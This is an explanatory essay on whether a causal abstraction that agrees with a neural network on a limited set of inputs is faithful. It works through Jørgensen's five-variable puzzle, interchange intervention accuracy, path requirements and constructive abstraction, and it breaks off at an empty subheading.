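# Is agreement on a limited set of inputs enough for a causal abstraction to be faithful?

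## What does it mean for a simple causal model to be faithful to a neural network?

A neural network turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions on lists of numbers. Anyone who has the network's weights, the numbers set during training, can compute every step, change any step and see what happens. But a full listing of the arithmetic is too long to be of much use to a human reader, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of trained networks, look for a short procedure that the arithmetic implements. An example is "the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third."

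A description like that can get every output right and still be wrong about the steps, so the field needs a standard of correctness, and its usual word for meeting the standard is "faithful". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, repeat the informal definition: an explanation is faithful to the degree that it captures the "true reasoning process behind a model's behavior". This is hard to apply as it stands, since nobody has a separate record of the true reasoning process to hold the explanation against. Causal abstraction, the theory that their paper develops, offers something one can check. Treat the explanation and the network as two causal models, change things inside both, and see whether the changes have matching effects. (In causal discovery, the study of how to infer causal structure from statistical data, "faithfulness" has an unrelated technical sense: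 that every statistical independence in the data follows from the structure of the causal graph.)

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the values of others. For example, the chain X → Y → Z could have the equations Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1. Nothing in the chain determines X, so we have to supply its value. If we set X to 3, the equations give Y = 6 and Z = 7. The list (3, 6, 7) is called the model's solution because it gives each variable one value and satisfies every equation.

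An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of the value its equation would give. The intervention do(Y=10) removes the equation for Y and sets Y to 10. X stays at 3 and Z becomes 11, so the solution is now (3, 10, 11). Supplying an input is also an intervention, because it sets X.

Interventions can distinguish models that behave identically when left undisturbed. For example, a second model could keep Y = 2X but compute Z directly from X, as Z = 2X + 1. Without intervention, it agrees with the chain on all three variables for every value of X. But under do(Y=10) with X = 3, the chain gives Z = 11 and the second model gives Z = 7, because Y causes Z only in the chain. In the second model, Y tracks Z perfectly because both are computed from X.

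A neural network can be written directly as a causal model. Each activation, the number that a unit holds while the network processes an input, becomes a variable. Its equation is the one the network already uses, a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations passed through a non-linear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An intervention overwrites an activation in the middle of a run. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, which gives them an advantage over those who study brains, weather or economies.

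Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a network of thirteen variables by hand to show how this works. It takes four inputs, x₁ to x₄, here each 0 or 1, and reports whether two pairs stand in the same relation, meaning that both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The first hidden layer has four units, which hold ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). Write d₁ for the sum of the first two units and d₂ for the sum of the last two, so that each is 0 when its pair is equal and 1 when it is not. A second hidden layer of four units and a final unit y then compute

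$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,d_1 - 0.99\,d_2\big).$$

The minus signs come from the formula that Geiger and colleagues give for a larger version of the network. They matter because with plus signs the output would be wrong whenever both pairs are unequal. As written, y is 0 when both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and 0.01 when only one pair is equal.

The proposed explanation is a causal model much smaller than the network. B₁ is 1 if the two items in the first pair are equal and 0 if not, B₂ does the same for the second pair, and C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. We want to know whether the network does this.

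### When one model abstracts another

To compare the two models one needs a way to translate between them. Call the network, or whatever detailed system one wants to explain, the low-level model M, and the simple model offered as its explanation the high-level model M\*. The alignment map, written τ, takes a full list of low-level values and returns a list of high-level values. A second map, ω, takes an intervention on the low-level model and returns its counterpart on the high-level one. Definition 25 in *Causal Abstraction* then requires, for every intervention I under consideration,

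$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(M^*_{\omega(I)}\big).$$

On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first and then runs the simple model. Both routes have to arrive at the same high-level values. Geiger and colleagues call the relation an "exact transformation"; "causal abstraction" is the more familiar name for the idea. (They also require ω to preserve inclusion, so that if one low-level intervention contains another, their translations do as well.)

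The hand-built network illustrates this condition. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair is equal and the second is not, so d₁ = 0, d₂ = 1 and y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. A positive y translates to C = 0, which matches the simple model, where B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. Suppose we then overwrite the last two units of the first hidden layer with zeros, the values they would have had if the second pair were equal. The network now gives y = 0, which translates to C = 1. The corresponding intervention in the simple model, do(B₂=1), also gives C = 1.

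This example has more structure than Definition 25 requires, since that definition lets a high-level variable depend on any mixture of low-level variables. Constructive abstraction (Definition 33) is stricter. It assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups, and allows one leftover group that corresponds to no high-level variable. Each high-level variable has a map from its group's values to its own values, and these maps determine τ and ω. Setting a whole group in the network corresponds to setting its high-level variable. In the example, B₁ gets the first two hidden units, B₂ gets the next two, and C gets y, while the entire second hidden layer goes into the leftover group.

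Trained networks are seldom this neatly organized. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that, in a network trained on a task of this kind, researchers found no direct grouping of units that worked. They found one that did after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, so that each new coordinate mixed several units. The definitions allow for this by letting the analyst re-describe the network's variables before grouping them.

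Both τ and ω may be partial functions, an important detail because it means they can leave some low-level values and some interventions untranslated. An earlier version of constructive abstraction, by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, required each group's map to cover every value. Geiger and colleagues dropped this requirement for flexibility.

The thirteen-variable network needs that flexibility. Its map for B₁ returns 1 if the first two hidden units are equal. With inputs of 0 and 1, those units only take the values (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). But an experimenter can set both to 5, which makes them equal, so B₁ should be 1. If the second pair is also equal, the simple model gives C = 1. In the network, however, d₁ is 10 and y is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which translates to C = 0. The abstraction therefore fails unless the map has no entry for (5, 5), which would exclude the intervention from the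 test.

Leaving it out seems reasonable, since no input produces (5, 5) and the explanation was presumably never about such states. Still, the analyst has chosen which values and interventions count, and a different choice can lead to a different verdict on whether M\* abstracts M, even for the same network and explanation.

### Interchange interventions and their score

In practice, researchers often set internal variables only to values that some input produces. An interchange intervention (Definition 44) does this with two inputs, a base and a source. Researchers run one model on the source and record the value of an internal variable, then run the model on the base with that variable set to the recorded value. They do the same to the aligned variable in the other model and compare the results.

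A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab explains the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, holds their sum S in a particular hidden unit, and then adds the third. With (1, 3, 5) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input, S in the causal model is 4 on the base and 9 on the source. Replacing the 4 with the 9 changes the causal model's output on the base from 9 to 9 + 5 = 14. If the same swap at the hidden unit also makes the network output 14, that is a piece of evidence for the hypothesis.

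Suppose the hypothesis is false, and the hidden unit instead holds the sum of the second and third numbers, to which the network then adds the first. The network's outputs are still correct for every possible input. The swaps give the following results.

| Base | Source | Causal model's output | Network's output | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 5) | (1, 3, 5) | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 + 8 = 9 | yes |
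| (1, 3, 5) | (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 5 = 14 | 1 + 11 = 12 | no |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 3, 5) | 4 + 6 = 10 | 4 + 8 = 12 | no |
| (4, 5, 6) | (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 6 = 15 | 4 + 11 = 15 | yes |

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA (Definition 48), is the share of interchange interventions after which the two models give the same output. Here it is 2 out of 4, or 50%, for a network whose ordinary accuracy is 100%. Both matches come from swapping an input with itself, which changes nothing, so only the swaps between different inputs distinguish the two procedures. Geiger and colleagues note that IIA equals ordinary accuracy when an input can be swapped only with itself.

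Two features of the score limit what it can prove. It compares only outputs, whereas Definition 25 compares every high-level variable, and it averages over a distribution of interventions that the analyst picks. A complete check gets large quickly, even for toy problems. The larger version of the pair-matching network takes one of three shapes in each of four positions, so it has 81 possible inputs. There are 81², or 6,561, combinations of a base with one source, and 81³, or 531,441, combinations of a base with two sources, one for each intermediate variable. The network's designers could run code over all of these and confirm that the abstraction holds for every one. Nobody can enumerate a language model's inputs, so researchers work with a sample.

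### Same outputs, different steps

Logicians use the words "extensional" and "intensional" to distinguish what the adder outputs from how it computes it. Two functions or programs are in extensional agreement over a set of inputs if they give the same output on each one. An intensional property (spelled with an s and unrelated to intentions) is a fact about how a function computes its output, so two procedures with the same outputs can differ in their intensional properties.

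Sorting is the standard illustration. Mergesort, as presented in the lecture notes *15-150 Lecture 6*, splits a list into two halves, sorts each half by the same method and merges the results. Given 3, 1, 4, 2, it sorts the halves into 1, 3 and 2, 4, then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Quicksort has the same specification, as Flener notes in slides for a course at Uppsala University, but it works by partition. It takes an element, say the leading 3, puts the smaller numbers (1, 2) on one side and the rest (4) on the other, sorts each side and joins everything in order. Both algorithms return 1, 2, 3, 4, and their outputs match on every list of numbers.

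An intervention can distinguish mergesort from quicksort. Suppose we replace the second sorted sublist with a single 0 just before the final step. Mergesort merges 1, 3 with 0 and returns 0, 1, 3, which is still in order because merging compares the numbers again. Quicksort joins 1, 2, then 3, then 0, and returns 1, 2, 3, 0. It joins them without comparing the numbers again because it relies on the partition having put everything on the correct side. That reliance is an intensional property, and no input list would reveal it in the outputs of the unmodified programs.

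Trained networks differ in the same way. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s so far in a binary sequence is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then used interchange interventions to find the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer in each network. A set counted as sufficient if swapping its values produced the expected output more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

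Researchers widely agree that a mechanistic explanation must do more than produce correct outputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard do not count the theory of recursive functions as a computational model in their sense, because it captures the computable functions only extensionally. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their internal steps also match. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise holds that equal outputs are not enough if the algorithms behind them differ.

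Yet both of these works define explanatory faithfulness relative to a distribution of data. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly gives a formal definition of a circuit (a part of a network that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own) relative to a stated set of inputs. Internals can match on some inputs and not on others, so requiring them to match leaves open whether a match on a limited set of inputs is enough.

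In the adder example, IIA depends on which inputs we swap between. Suppose we keep the false hypothesis and the base (1, 3, 5), but replace (4, 5, 6) with (2, 7, 6). If we swap in the partial sum from (2, 7, 6), the causal model gives 9 + 5 = 14 and the network gives 1 + 13 = 14. In the other direction, the causal model gives 4 + 6 = 10 and the network gives 2 + 8 = 10. IIA is now 100%, although the network still adds the second and third numbers first. The two inputs happen to have the same difference between their first and third numbers, and swaps between such inputs give the same output under both procedures.

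If the explanation is meant to cover only these inputs, the problem can't be blamed on an unlucky sample or fixed by testing more inputs. The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* raises this problem with a five-variable model and two inputs on which an explanation that names the wrong cause passes every check. Is a high-level model faithful to a network if it matches the network on every input in a limited set, and under every intervention that the analyst has chosen to count?

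## How can a wrong explanation pass every test on two inputs?

The adder reached an IIA of 100% partly because IIA compares only outputs. Reading the hidden unit would have exposed the mistake on the first input, (1, 3, 5), where the unit should hold 1 + 3 = 4 under the hypothesis but holds 8. A wrong hypothesis is harder to catch when the intermediate values match too. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, which Frederik Hytting Jørgensen posted on LessWrong in July 2025, gives such a case. Jørgensen thanks Thomas Icard and Atticus Geiger, two co-authors of *Causal Abstraction*, for discussing the puzzle with him.

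### Two models and a wrong alignment

The low-level model M has five variables, each of which is 0 or 1. X₁ and X₂ are the inputs. X₃ copies X₁, and X₅, the output, copies X₃. X₄ doesn't affect the output. It is 0 on the input (0, 0) and 1 on (1, 1), as a copy of X₂ would be, but using any other equation for it wouldn't change anything below. So the output equals X₁, and X₂ has no effect on it.

M receives only two inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X₁ and X₂ are always equal. This is slightly irregular, because a causal model normally allows every combination of its variables' values. Jørgensen suggests that readers who mind can treat the pair (X₁, X₂) as a single variable with two possible values.

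The high-level model M\* is a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, in which each variable copies the one before. There is nothing wrong with the chain itself. If Y₁ stands for X₁, Y₂ for X₃ and Y₃ for X₅, it correctly describes M as a model that copies its first input twice. But Jørgensen asks what happens if Y₁ stands for X₂ instead. The alignment map is then

$$\tau(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, x_5) = (x_2, x_3, x_5),$$

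and the explanation now amounts to the claim that M copies its *second* input. That is false, and someone who relied on it to control M's output would reach for the wrong variable.

### The six checks

Jørgensen's criterion for abstraction runs in the opposite direction from Definition 25. For each intervention on an intermediate variable of the high-level model, it requires a low-level intervention that has the matching effect on every permitted input. Here the only intermediate variable is Y₂, and the counterpart of do(Y₂=y) is do(X₃=y). When there is no intervention on the high-level model, there is none on the low-level model either. Two inputs and three conditions give six checks.

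Take the input (0, 0) with do(Y₂=1). In M, we set X₃ to 1. X₁ and X₂ stay at 0, and X₅ copies X₃, so it becomes 1. The alignment map picks out X₂, X₃ and X₅, which gives (0, 1, 1). In M\*, Y₁ takes the value of X₂, which is 0. We set Y₂ to 1 and Y₃ copies it, so the result is also (0, 1, 1). M and M\* agree in the other five cases too.

| Input (X₁, X₂) | Intervention on M\* | Intervention on M | M, translated: (X₂, X₃, X₅) | M\*: (Y₁, Y₂, Y₃) | Match |
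|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | none | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | yes |
| (0, 0) | do(Y₂=0) | do(X₃=0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | yes |
| (0, 0) | do(Y₂=1) | do(X₃=1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | yes |
| (1, 1) | none | none | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | yes |
| (1, 1) | do(Y₂=0) | do(X₃=0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | yes |
| (1, 1) | do(Y₂=1) | do(X₃=1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | yes |

All six checks pass. Each compares three variables, so reading the intermediate value doesn't help here, though it would have with the adder. Two of the four interventions set X₃ to the value it already had. The other two reverse the output, and M\* gets the reversal right both times. Intervening on the output as well adds nothing: if we also allow do(Y₃=0) and do(Y₃=1), with do(X₅=0) and do(X₅=1) as their counterparts, there are nine conditions for each input, and all eighteen checks pass.

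The wrong explanation also gets a perfect IIA score on these two inputs, which form four pairs of base and source. A source of (0, 0) puts a 0 into both X₃ and Y₂, and a source of (1, 1) puts a 1 into both. After each swap, both models output the value swapped in, so they agree on all four pairs.

| Base | Source | Value swapped in | Output of M\* | Output of M | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
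| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

That is 4 out of 4, or 100%. Self-swaps don't account for the score, since both swaps between different inputs match as well.

A researcher following common practice would report this as a success. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods, counts a high-level model as an abstraction when every interchange intervention on it gives the same output as the aligned intervention on the network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses IIA to measure faithfulness. On these two inputs, the false explanation meets MIB's standard and has perfect IIA.

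The wrong explanation also satisfies Definition 25 if we consider only interventions that set the inputs to (0, 0) or (1, 1), with or without also setting X₃. Let ω translate "set both inputs to x" as do(Y₁=x) and "set X₃ to y" as do(Y₂=y). The definition then requires exactly the equations in the six rows of the first table. The further condition on ω also holds, because adding a value for X₃ to an intervention always adds a value for Y₂ to its translation.

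### Why the checks miss the error

With the wrong alignment, M\* amounts to the false claim that X₃ copies X₂ in M (the link from Y₁ to Y₂) and the true claim that X₅ copies X₃ (the link from Y₂ to Y₃).

The false claim is the equation for Y₂, which do(Y₂=y) removes. The matching intervention in M, do(X₃=y), removes the equation that contradicts this claim by making X₃ a copy of X₁. The only link left to test is the true one, so the two models must agree. The four checks that involve an intervention would therefore pass whichever input Y₁ stood for.

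The remaining two checks involve no intervention. In these, M\* does depend on the false link, since it gives Y₂ the value of X₂, while in M the variable X₃ gets its value from X₁. M\* and M would disagree if X₁ and X₂ differed, but X₁ and X₂ are equal on both inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Interchange interventions don't escape this. The value they swap in comes from a run on the source with nothing cut, and M\* does use the false link in that run. But the source is also one of the two permitted inputs, so the same number reaches Y₂ from X₂ as reaches X₃ from X₁.

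Suppose two wall switches are taped together so that they always move as one, and only the left switch is connected to the lamp. A visitor believes the right one is. When she flips the pair, the lamp goes on and off as she expects. It also responds as she expects when she opens the wall and applies current directly to the lamp's wire. She can't learn from either experiment which switch the wire comes from. The second experiment intervenes inside the mechanism, but it bypasses the switches.

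The correct alignment, with Y₁ standing for X₁, passes the same six checks with the same numbers in every cell. On the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), "take the first number" and "take the second number" are the same function, because both return 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The criterion uses only the values that the alignment map returns, so it can't pass one alignment and fail the other. Repeating the checks or averaging them differently wouldn't distinguish the two alignments. In M, X₁ causes the output and X₂ doesn't, and Jørgensen's complaint is that the theory does not reflect this obvious asymmetry.

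### What happens on (1, 0) and (0, 1)

Now let X₁ and X₂ differ. On the input (1, 0), M copies the 1 from X₁ to X₃ and then to X₅. X₂ is 0, so M's values translate to (0, 1, 1). M\* starts from Y₁ = 0 and copies it twice, which gives (0, 0, 0). The results differ in the intermediate variable and the output.

The error is reversed on (0, 1), where M's values translate to (1, 0, 0) but M\* gives (1, 1, 1). The false explanation therefore gets the output wrong on both remaining inputs. It is right on two of the four, which is no better than guessing, while the correct alignment is right on all four.

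Even on these new inputs, interventions on Y₂ fail to reveal anything. On (1, 0), do(Y₂=0) gives (0, 0, 0) in both models and do(Y₂=1) gives (0, 1, 1) in both. On (0, 1) the results are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), again in both. Of the six checks on the new inputs, four pass, and the two that fail are the ones in which nobody intervenes on anything inside the model. (An interchange intervention with (1, 0) as its source would fail, since the value it takes from that run is already wrong.)

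According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), if a high-level model is a constructive abstraction of a low-level one, then each high-level mechanism is "a faithful rendering" of the low-level mechanisms aligned with it. Its definition requires a match for every low-level input setting and every low-level intervention. Whether our example contradicts this guarantee depends on what "every" covers. If it covers all four inputs, M\* is not an abstraction of M under the wrong alignment, so the example does not contradict the guarantee. But if it covers only the two inputs that M actually receives, and we intervene only on X₃, then the condition holds even though "copy Y₁", read as "copy X₂", is a poor rendering of the mechanism that sets X₃.

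### How much the post claims

Jørgensen concludes that causal abstraction, as he formalizes it, does not correctly capture the computation in the low-level model. The six checks directly support this conclusion if we accept that an explanation can be wrong about M while agreeing with it on both permitted inputs. He appeals to the intensional properties of algorithms to answer the objection that such agreement is enough.

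He then extends the conclusion to similar formalizations, naming Definition 25 as an example. The post doesn't show how the conclusion carries over, but the translation above confirms it for one choice of interventions. A defender of the definition could reply that this was a poor choice. The theory doesn't settle whether it was. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* notes that the theory "does not specify *which* interventions should be evaluated".

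Jørgensen's broadest claim is that the puzzle has no easy fix and points to "a fundamental limitation" of the causal abstraction agenda, insofar as its definitions are supposed to provide mechanistic understanding or guarantees about behaviour. He states this as a belief and says he has not argued for it in the post. A reader could accept every row of the tables and still think that a modest change to the definition, or to how researchers choose their tests, would solve the problem.

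One reader commented that the example is an instance of something much more general, since new inputs can break any abstraction checked on a finite set. Jørgensen agreed and restated the point. Suppose M\* abstracts M on inputs 1 to *n*. If the output variable can take another value, one can build a model M⁺ that behaves exactly like M on those inputs but produces an output on input *n* + 1 that M\* doesn't predict. For example, M might copy any number, while M⁺ copies the numbers up to 100 and returns 0 for 101. Testing the explanation "it copies its input" on the numbers 1 to 100 can't distinguish the two. Jørgensen didn't find this surprising and wrote that researchers should think more about which assumptions would rule out such models.

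But Jørgensen's main complaint was that causal abstractions can misrepresent the mechanism, and when another reader asked whether he meant this even on the restricted inputs, he said yes. He agreed that they offer no guarantee about untested inputs, "but really, why would they?" Comparing M⁺ with M shows how the two problems differ. M⁺ has a special rule for 101 that plays no part in the first hundred runs, so "it copies its input" may be a good account of those runs. M has no special rule for (1, 0). X₃ copies X₁ there just as it does on (0, 0), and on Jørgensen's view the explanation was already wrong about (0, 0).

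## Which changes to the inputs or interventions would expose the error?

Let the values of M's two inputs be x₁ and x₂. The rules "Y₁ = x₁" and "Y₁ = x₂" agree on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a criterion that uses only M, M\* and the alignment map's values on those inputs cannot tell them apart.

Many repairs fail for this reason. For example, Geiger and colleagues define an approximate version of abstraction (Definition 41), in which the analyst picks a distance measure for high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic such as the average. No combination of these choices distinguishes the two rules if the inputs stay equal.

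The rules "Y₁ is 1 if both inputs are 1" and "Y₁ is 1 if at least one input is 1" also give the same outputs on (0, 0) and (1, 1). So the chain M\* could equally well stand for the claim that M computes AND or the claim that it computes OR.

We can tell these rules apart by including inputs on which they differ, by allowing interventions that make X₁ and X₂ differ, or by letting the criterion depend on something other than the map's values, such as M's wiring. Jørgensen shows that the false explanation fails on (1, 0). The other results below follow from the definitions by direct calculation.

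### Admitting the other two inputs

Testing all four inputs under three conditions (no intervention, do(Y₂=0) and do(Y₂=1)) gives 12 checks, and there are 16 pairs of base and source to swap. After a swap, M outputs the source's x₁, and M\* outputs the source's value of Y₁. The base doesn't affect either output, so a swap fails exactly when the rule gives the wrong value on the source.

| Rule for Y₁ | Value on (1, 0) | Value on (0, 1) | Checks passed | IIA |
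|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (correct) | 1 | 0 | 12 of 12 | 16 of 16 |
| x₂ | 0, wrong | 1, wrong | 10 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| both inputs are 1 | 0, wrong | 0 | 11 of 12 | 12 of 16 |
| at least one input is 1 | 1 | 1, wrong | 11 of 12 | 12 of 16 |

The wrong alignment now fails, but how badly depends on the metric. It passes 83% of the checks but has an IIA of only 50%. Eight of the 12 checks set Y₂, so they raise the pass rate without testing the false link.

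Testing either (1, 0) or (0, 1) exposes the x₂ rule. But (1, 0) doesn't expose the OR rule and (0, 1) doesn't expose the AND rule, so only testing both rules out every candidate except x₁.

The new inputs lower the average score only in proportion to how often they occur. If X₁ and X₂ differ on a share p of the sources, the swap fails for each of those sources under the x₂ rule, so IIA is 1 − p. When p is 1%, the false explanation scores 99%, and a researcher who reports only the average would probably take that for a success. The individual failures are still informative, because they all come from sources where X₁ and X₂ differ.

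Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, warned about this kind of dependence. One of their objections to exact transformation, in its original probabilistic form, was that significant differences between two models can disappear under the right probability distribution. A distribution that gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) zero probability is an example. They proposed a stricter relation, uniform transformation, which must hold for every distribution. The wrong alignment fails it because some distributions give (1, 0) positive probability.

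*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives another example in which an exact transformation guarantees little. The relation still holds after the high-level model has lost one causal relationship, and it also holds under several counterintuitive alignment maps.

### Setting X₂ on its own

Intervening on X₂ alone would expose the error, even with only the two original inputs, because it makes X₂ differ from X₁. From (0, 0), do(X₂=1) leaves X₁, X₃ and X₅ at 0, so M's values translate to (1, 0, 0). The counterpart in M\*, do(Y₁=1), gives (1, 1, 1). From (1, 1), do(X₂=0) gives (0, 1, 1) in M, while its counterpart in M\* gives (0, 0, 0).

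Setting do(X₂=1) from (0, 0) may seem the same as the previous change, since it leaves M in the same state as the input (0, 1) does. Someone who says that the explanation covers only equal inputs could reject both changes by arguing that this state never comes up.

But the original criterion already allows states that no input produces. With the input (0, 0), do(X₃=1) makes X₃ differ from X₁, which never happens without an intervention because X₃ copies X₁. If that state is a fair test of the explanation, we need another reason to exclude do(X₂=1).

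One possible reason is that the explanation concerns what happens inside the network after an input arrives. The standard definition of an interchange intervention, Definition 44 in Geiger and colleagues, reflects this by allowing swaps on any variable except an input. Without that exception, taking X₂ from the source (1, 1) and putting it into the base (0, 0) would be an ordinary interchange intervention, identical to do(X₂=1). Of the four pairs of permitted inputs, only the two self-swaps would then match, so IIA would be 50% without any new inputs.

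Researchers disagree about how many interventions an abstraction should hold under. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines "input-restricted" forms of abstraction, which consider only interventions that inputs can produce. Beckers and Halpern define strong abstraction, which considers all potential interventions in a model. These include do(X₂=1), under which the wrong alignment fails.

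### Requiring a path for every arrow

We can test the abstraction without new inputs or interventions by looking at how M is wired. In M\*, an arrow runs from Y₁ to Y₂. If Y₁ stands for X₂ and Y₂ for X₃, we can check whether M contains any route from X₂ to X₃.

Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, connect this idea to the kind of abstraction considered so far. A functional abstraction maps values to values and requires interventions to match. A graphical abstraction groups the variables and keeps the arrows between groups. When some low-level variables are ungrouped, one group can have an arrow to another only if a directed path connects them in that direction and passes only through ungrouped variables. They prove that a consistent functional abstraction has an arrow only where the low-level model has such a path.

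The groups are {X₂}, {X₃} and {X₅}, with X₁ and X₄ left over. X₂ leads at most to X₄, which leads nowhere, so no path runs from X₂ to X₃ and the alignment fails. The correct alignment passes because X₁ leads to X₃ and X₃ leads to X₅. The test catches the false link, which do(Y₂=y) cuts and the equal inputs hide.

The wrong alignment passed its checks without a path, even though consistency implies one, for two reasons. First, Schooltink and Zennaro define consistency over interventions on every set of high-level variables, including Y₁ alone, which again means do(X₂=1). Second, they assume faithfulness in the statistical sense, that two variables are independent only where the graph implies it. M violates this on equal inputs, because once X₂ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₃, despite the arrow from X₁ to X₃. So in the two-input example, passing the checks doesn't guarantee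 a path, which has to be required separately.

Whether an alignment meets the requirement also depends on how we group the variables. In Jørgensen's notation, Y₁ corresponds to the pair (X₁, X₂), with a map that returns the second member. The path from X₁ to X₃ then counts as a path from the pair, so the wrong alignment meets the requirement. We could instead require a path from whichever member the map depends on. But on equal inputs, "return the first" and "return the second" are the same function, so we can't identify that member from the map's values.

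#### Dense networks

The path requirement is less useful in a neural network, because almost everything is connected to everything after it. In a fully connected layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of every unit in the previous layer. Geiger and colleagues count one variable as a parent of another if changing it can change the other's value for at least one setting of the remaining variables (Remark 6). Even a very small non-zero weight can be enough to make one unit a parent of another.

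Suppose M instead computes X₃ = X₁ + 0.001·X₂ and sets X₅ to 1 if X₃ is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. X₃ can now be 0, 0.001, 1 or 1.001, but X₅ still equals X₁ on all four inputs, so X₂ still makes no difference to the output. The wrong alignment nevertheless passes the graphical test, because there is a path from X₂ to X₅. It also passes the six original checks when X₃ = 0 translates to 0 and X₃ = 1.001 translates to 1.

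Schooltink and Zennaro prove the converse of the path requirement, that every low-level connection between groups appears as an arrow in the explanation, for alignment maps that never merge two low-level values into one. Explanations of neural networks usually merge values, so the result doesn't apply to them. Requiring the converse anyway would force nearly every possible forward arrow into the high-level model of a dense network, making it of little use as a simplification. To make the path requirement informative, we would have to decide which weights are small enough to ignore, and that depends on the sizes of the activations and what later layers do with them.

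Redrawing the variables can also create a path that the original units lack. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The neuron records whether the subject of the sentence is masculine or feminine, but has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. An alignment map can still define a new coordinate at 45 degrees between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping that coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman turns the difference in gender into a shift along the verb direction, so the new coordinate has a path to the output. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm's behaviour under intervention is necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient.

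### What constructive abstraction accepts

Definition 33, constructive abstraction, is stricter than Definition 25, but whether it excludes the wrong alignment depends on the group and the map chosen for Y₁. Suppose Y₂ still stands for X₃ and Y₃ for X₅.

| Group for Y₁ | Map | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ alone | x₂ | fails | do(X₂=1) gives (1, 0, 0) in M and (1, 1, 1) in M\* |
| X₁ and X₂ | x₂, on all four pairs | fails | (1, 0) gives (0, 1, 1) in M and (0, 0, 0) in M\* |
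| X₁ and X₂ | x₂, on equal pairs only | passes | M and M\* match under every intervention that counts |
| X₁ and X₂ | x₁, on all four pairs | passes | M and M\* match under every intervention that counts |

In the first row, X₁ is a leftover variable. Definition 33 does not translate interventions on leftover variables, so X₁ stays at its default value, assumed to be 0 in the table. If the default were 1, do(X₂=0) would fail instead. This version can't be restricted to equal inputs, because that would require setting X₁ and X₂ together.

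The third row uses a partial map, one with no value for (1, 0) or (0, 1), so interventions that set the inputs to an unequal pair have no translation and drop out of the test. If the default input is (0, 0), 27 interventions remain, because we can leave each of the three high-level variables alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1. All 27 match. If the default were (1, 0), the alignment map couldn't translate the model even with no intervention. One way around this for models with inputs, suggested in Remark 42, is to count only interventions that set every input.

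Write π for the map from (x₁, x₂) to Y₁. When nobody intervenes on X₃, M gives it the value x₁, while M\* gives Y₂ the value π(x₁, x₂). For the two to match, we need

$$\pi(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \quad \text{for every pair on which } \pi \text{ has a value.}$$

If π is defined on all four pairs, only one map satisfies the condition. If π is defined only on equal pairs, the condition can't distinguish x₁ from x₂. The verdict therefore depends on which pairs the analyst leaves out.

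Allowing partial maps was reasonable for the hand-built network, where the map had to exclude (5, 5), a state that no input produces. But if the only permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the same reasoning also excludes (1, 0).

Requiring the map to be total, meaning defined everywhere, would reject the third row. But this helps only if we describe M as a model that can receive unequal inputs. We could instead treat the pair as a single variable with two values, as Jørgensen suggests for readers who dislike the restricted range. The map would then be total, and "return the first" and "return the second" would be the same alignment. The formal relation would accept nothing false, since the pair does determine X₃, and the mistake would come from interpreting Y₁ as X₂.

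#### Merged values

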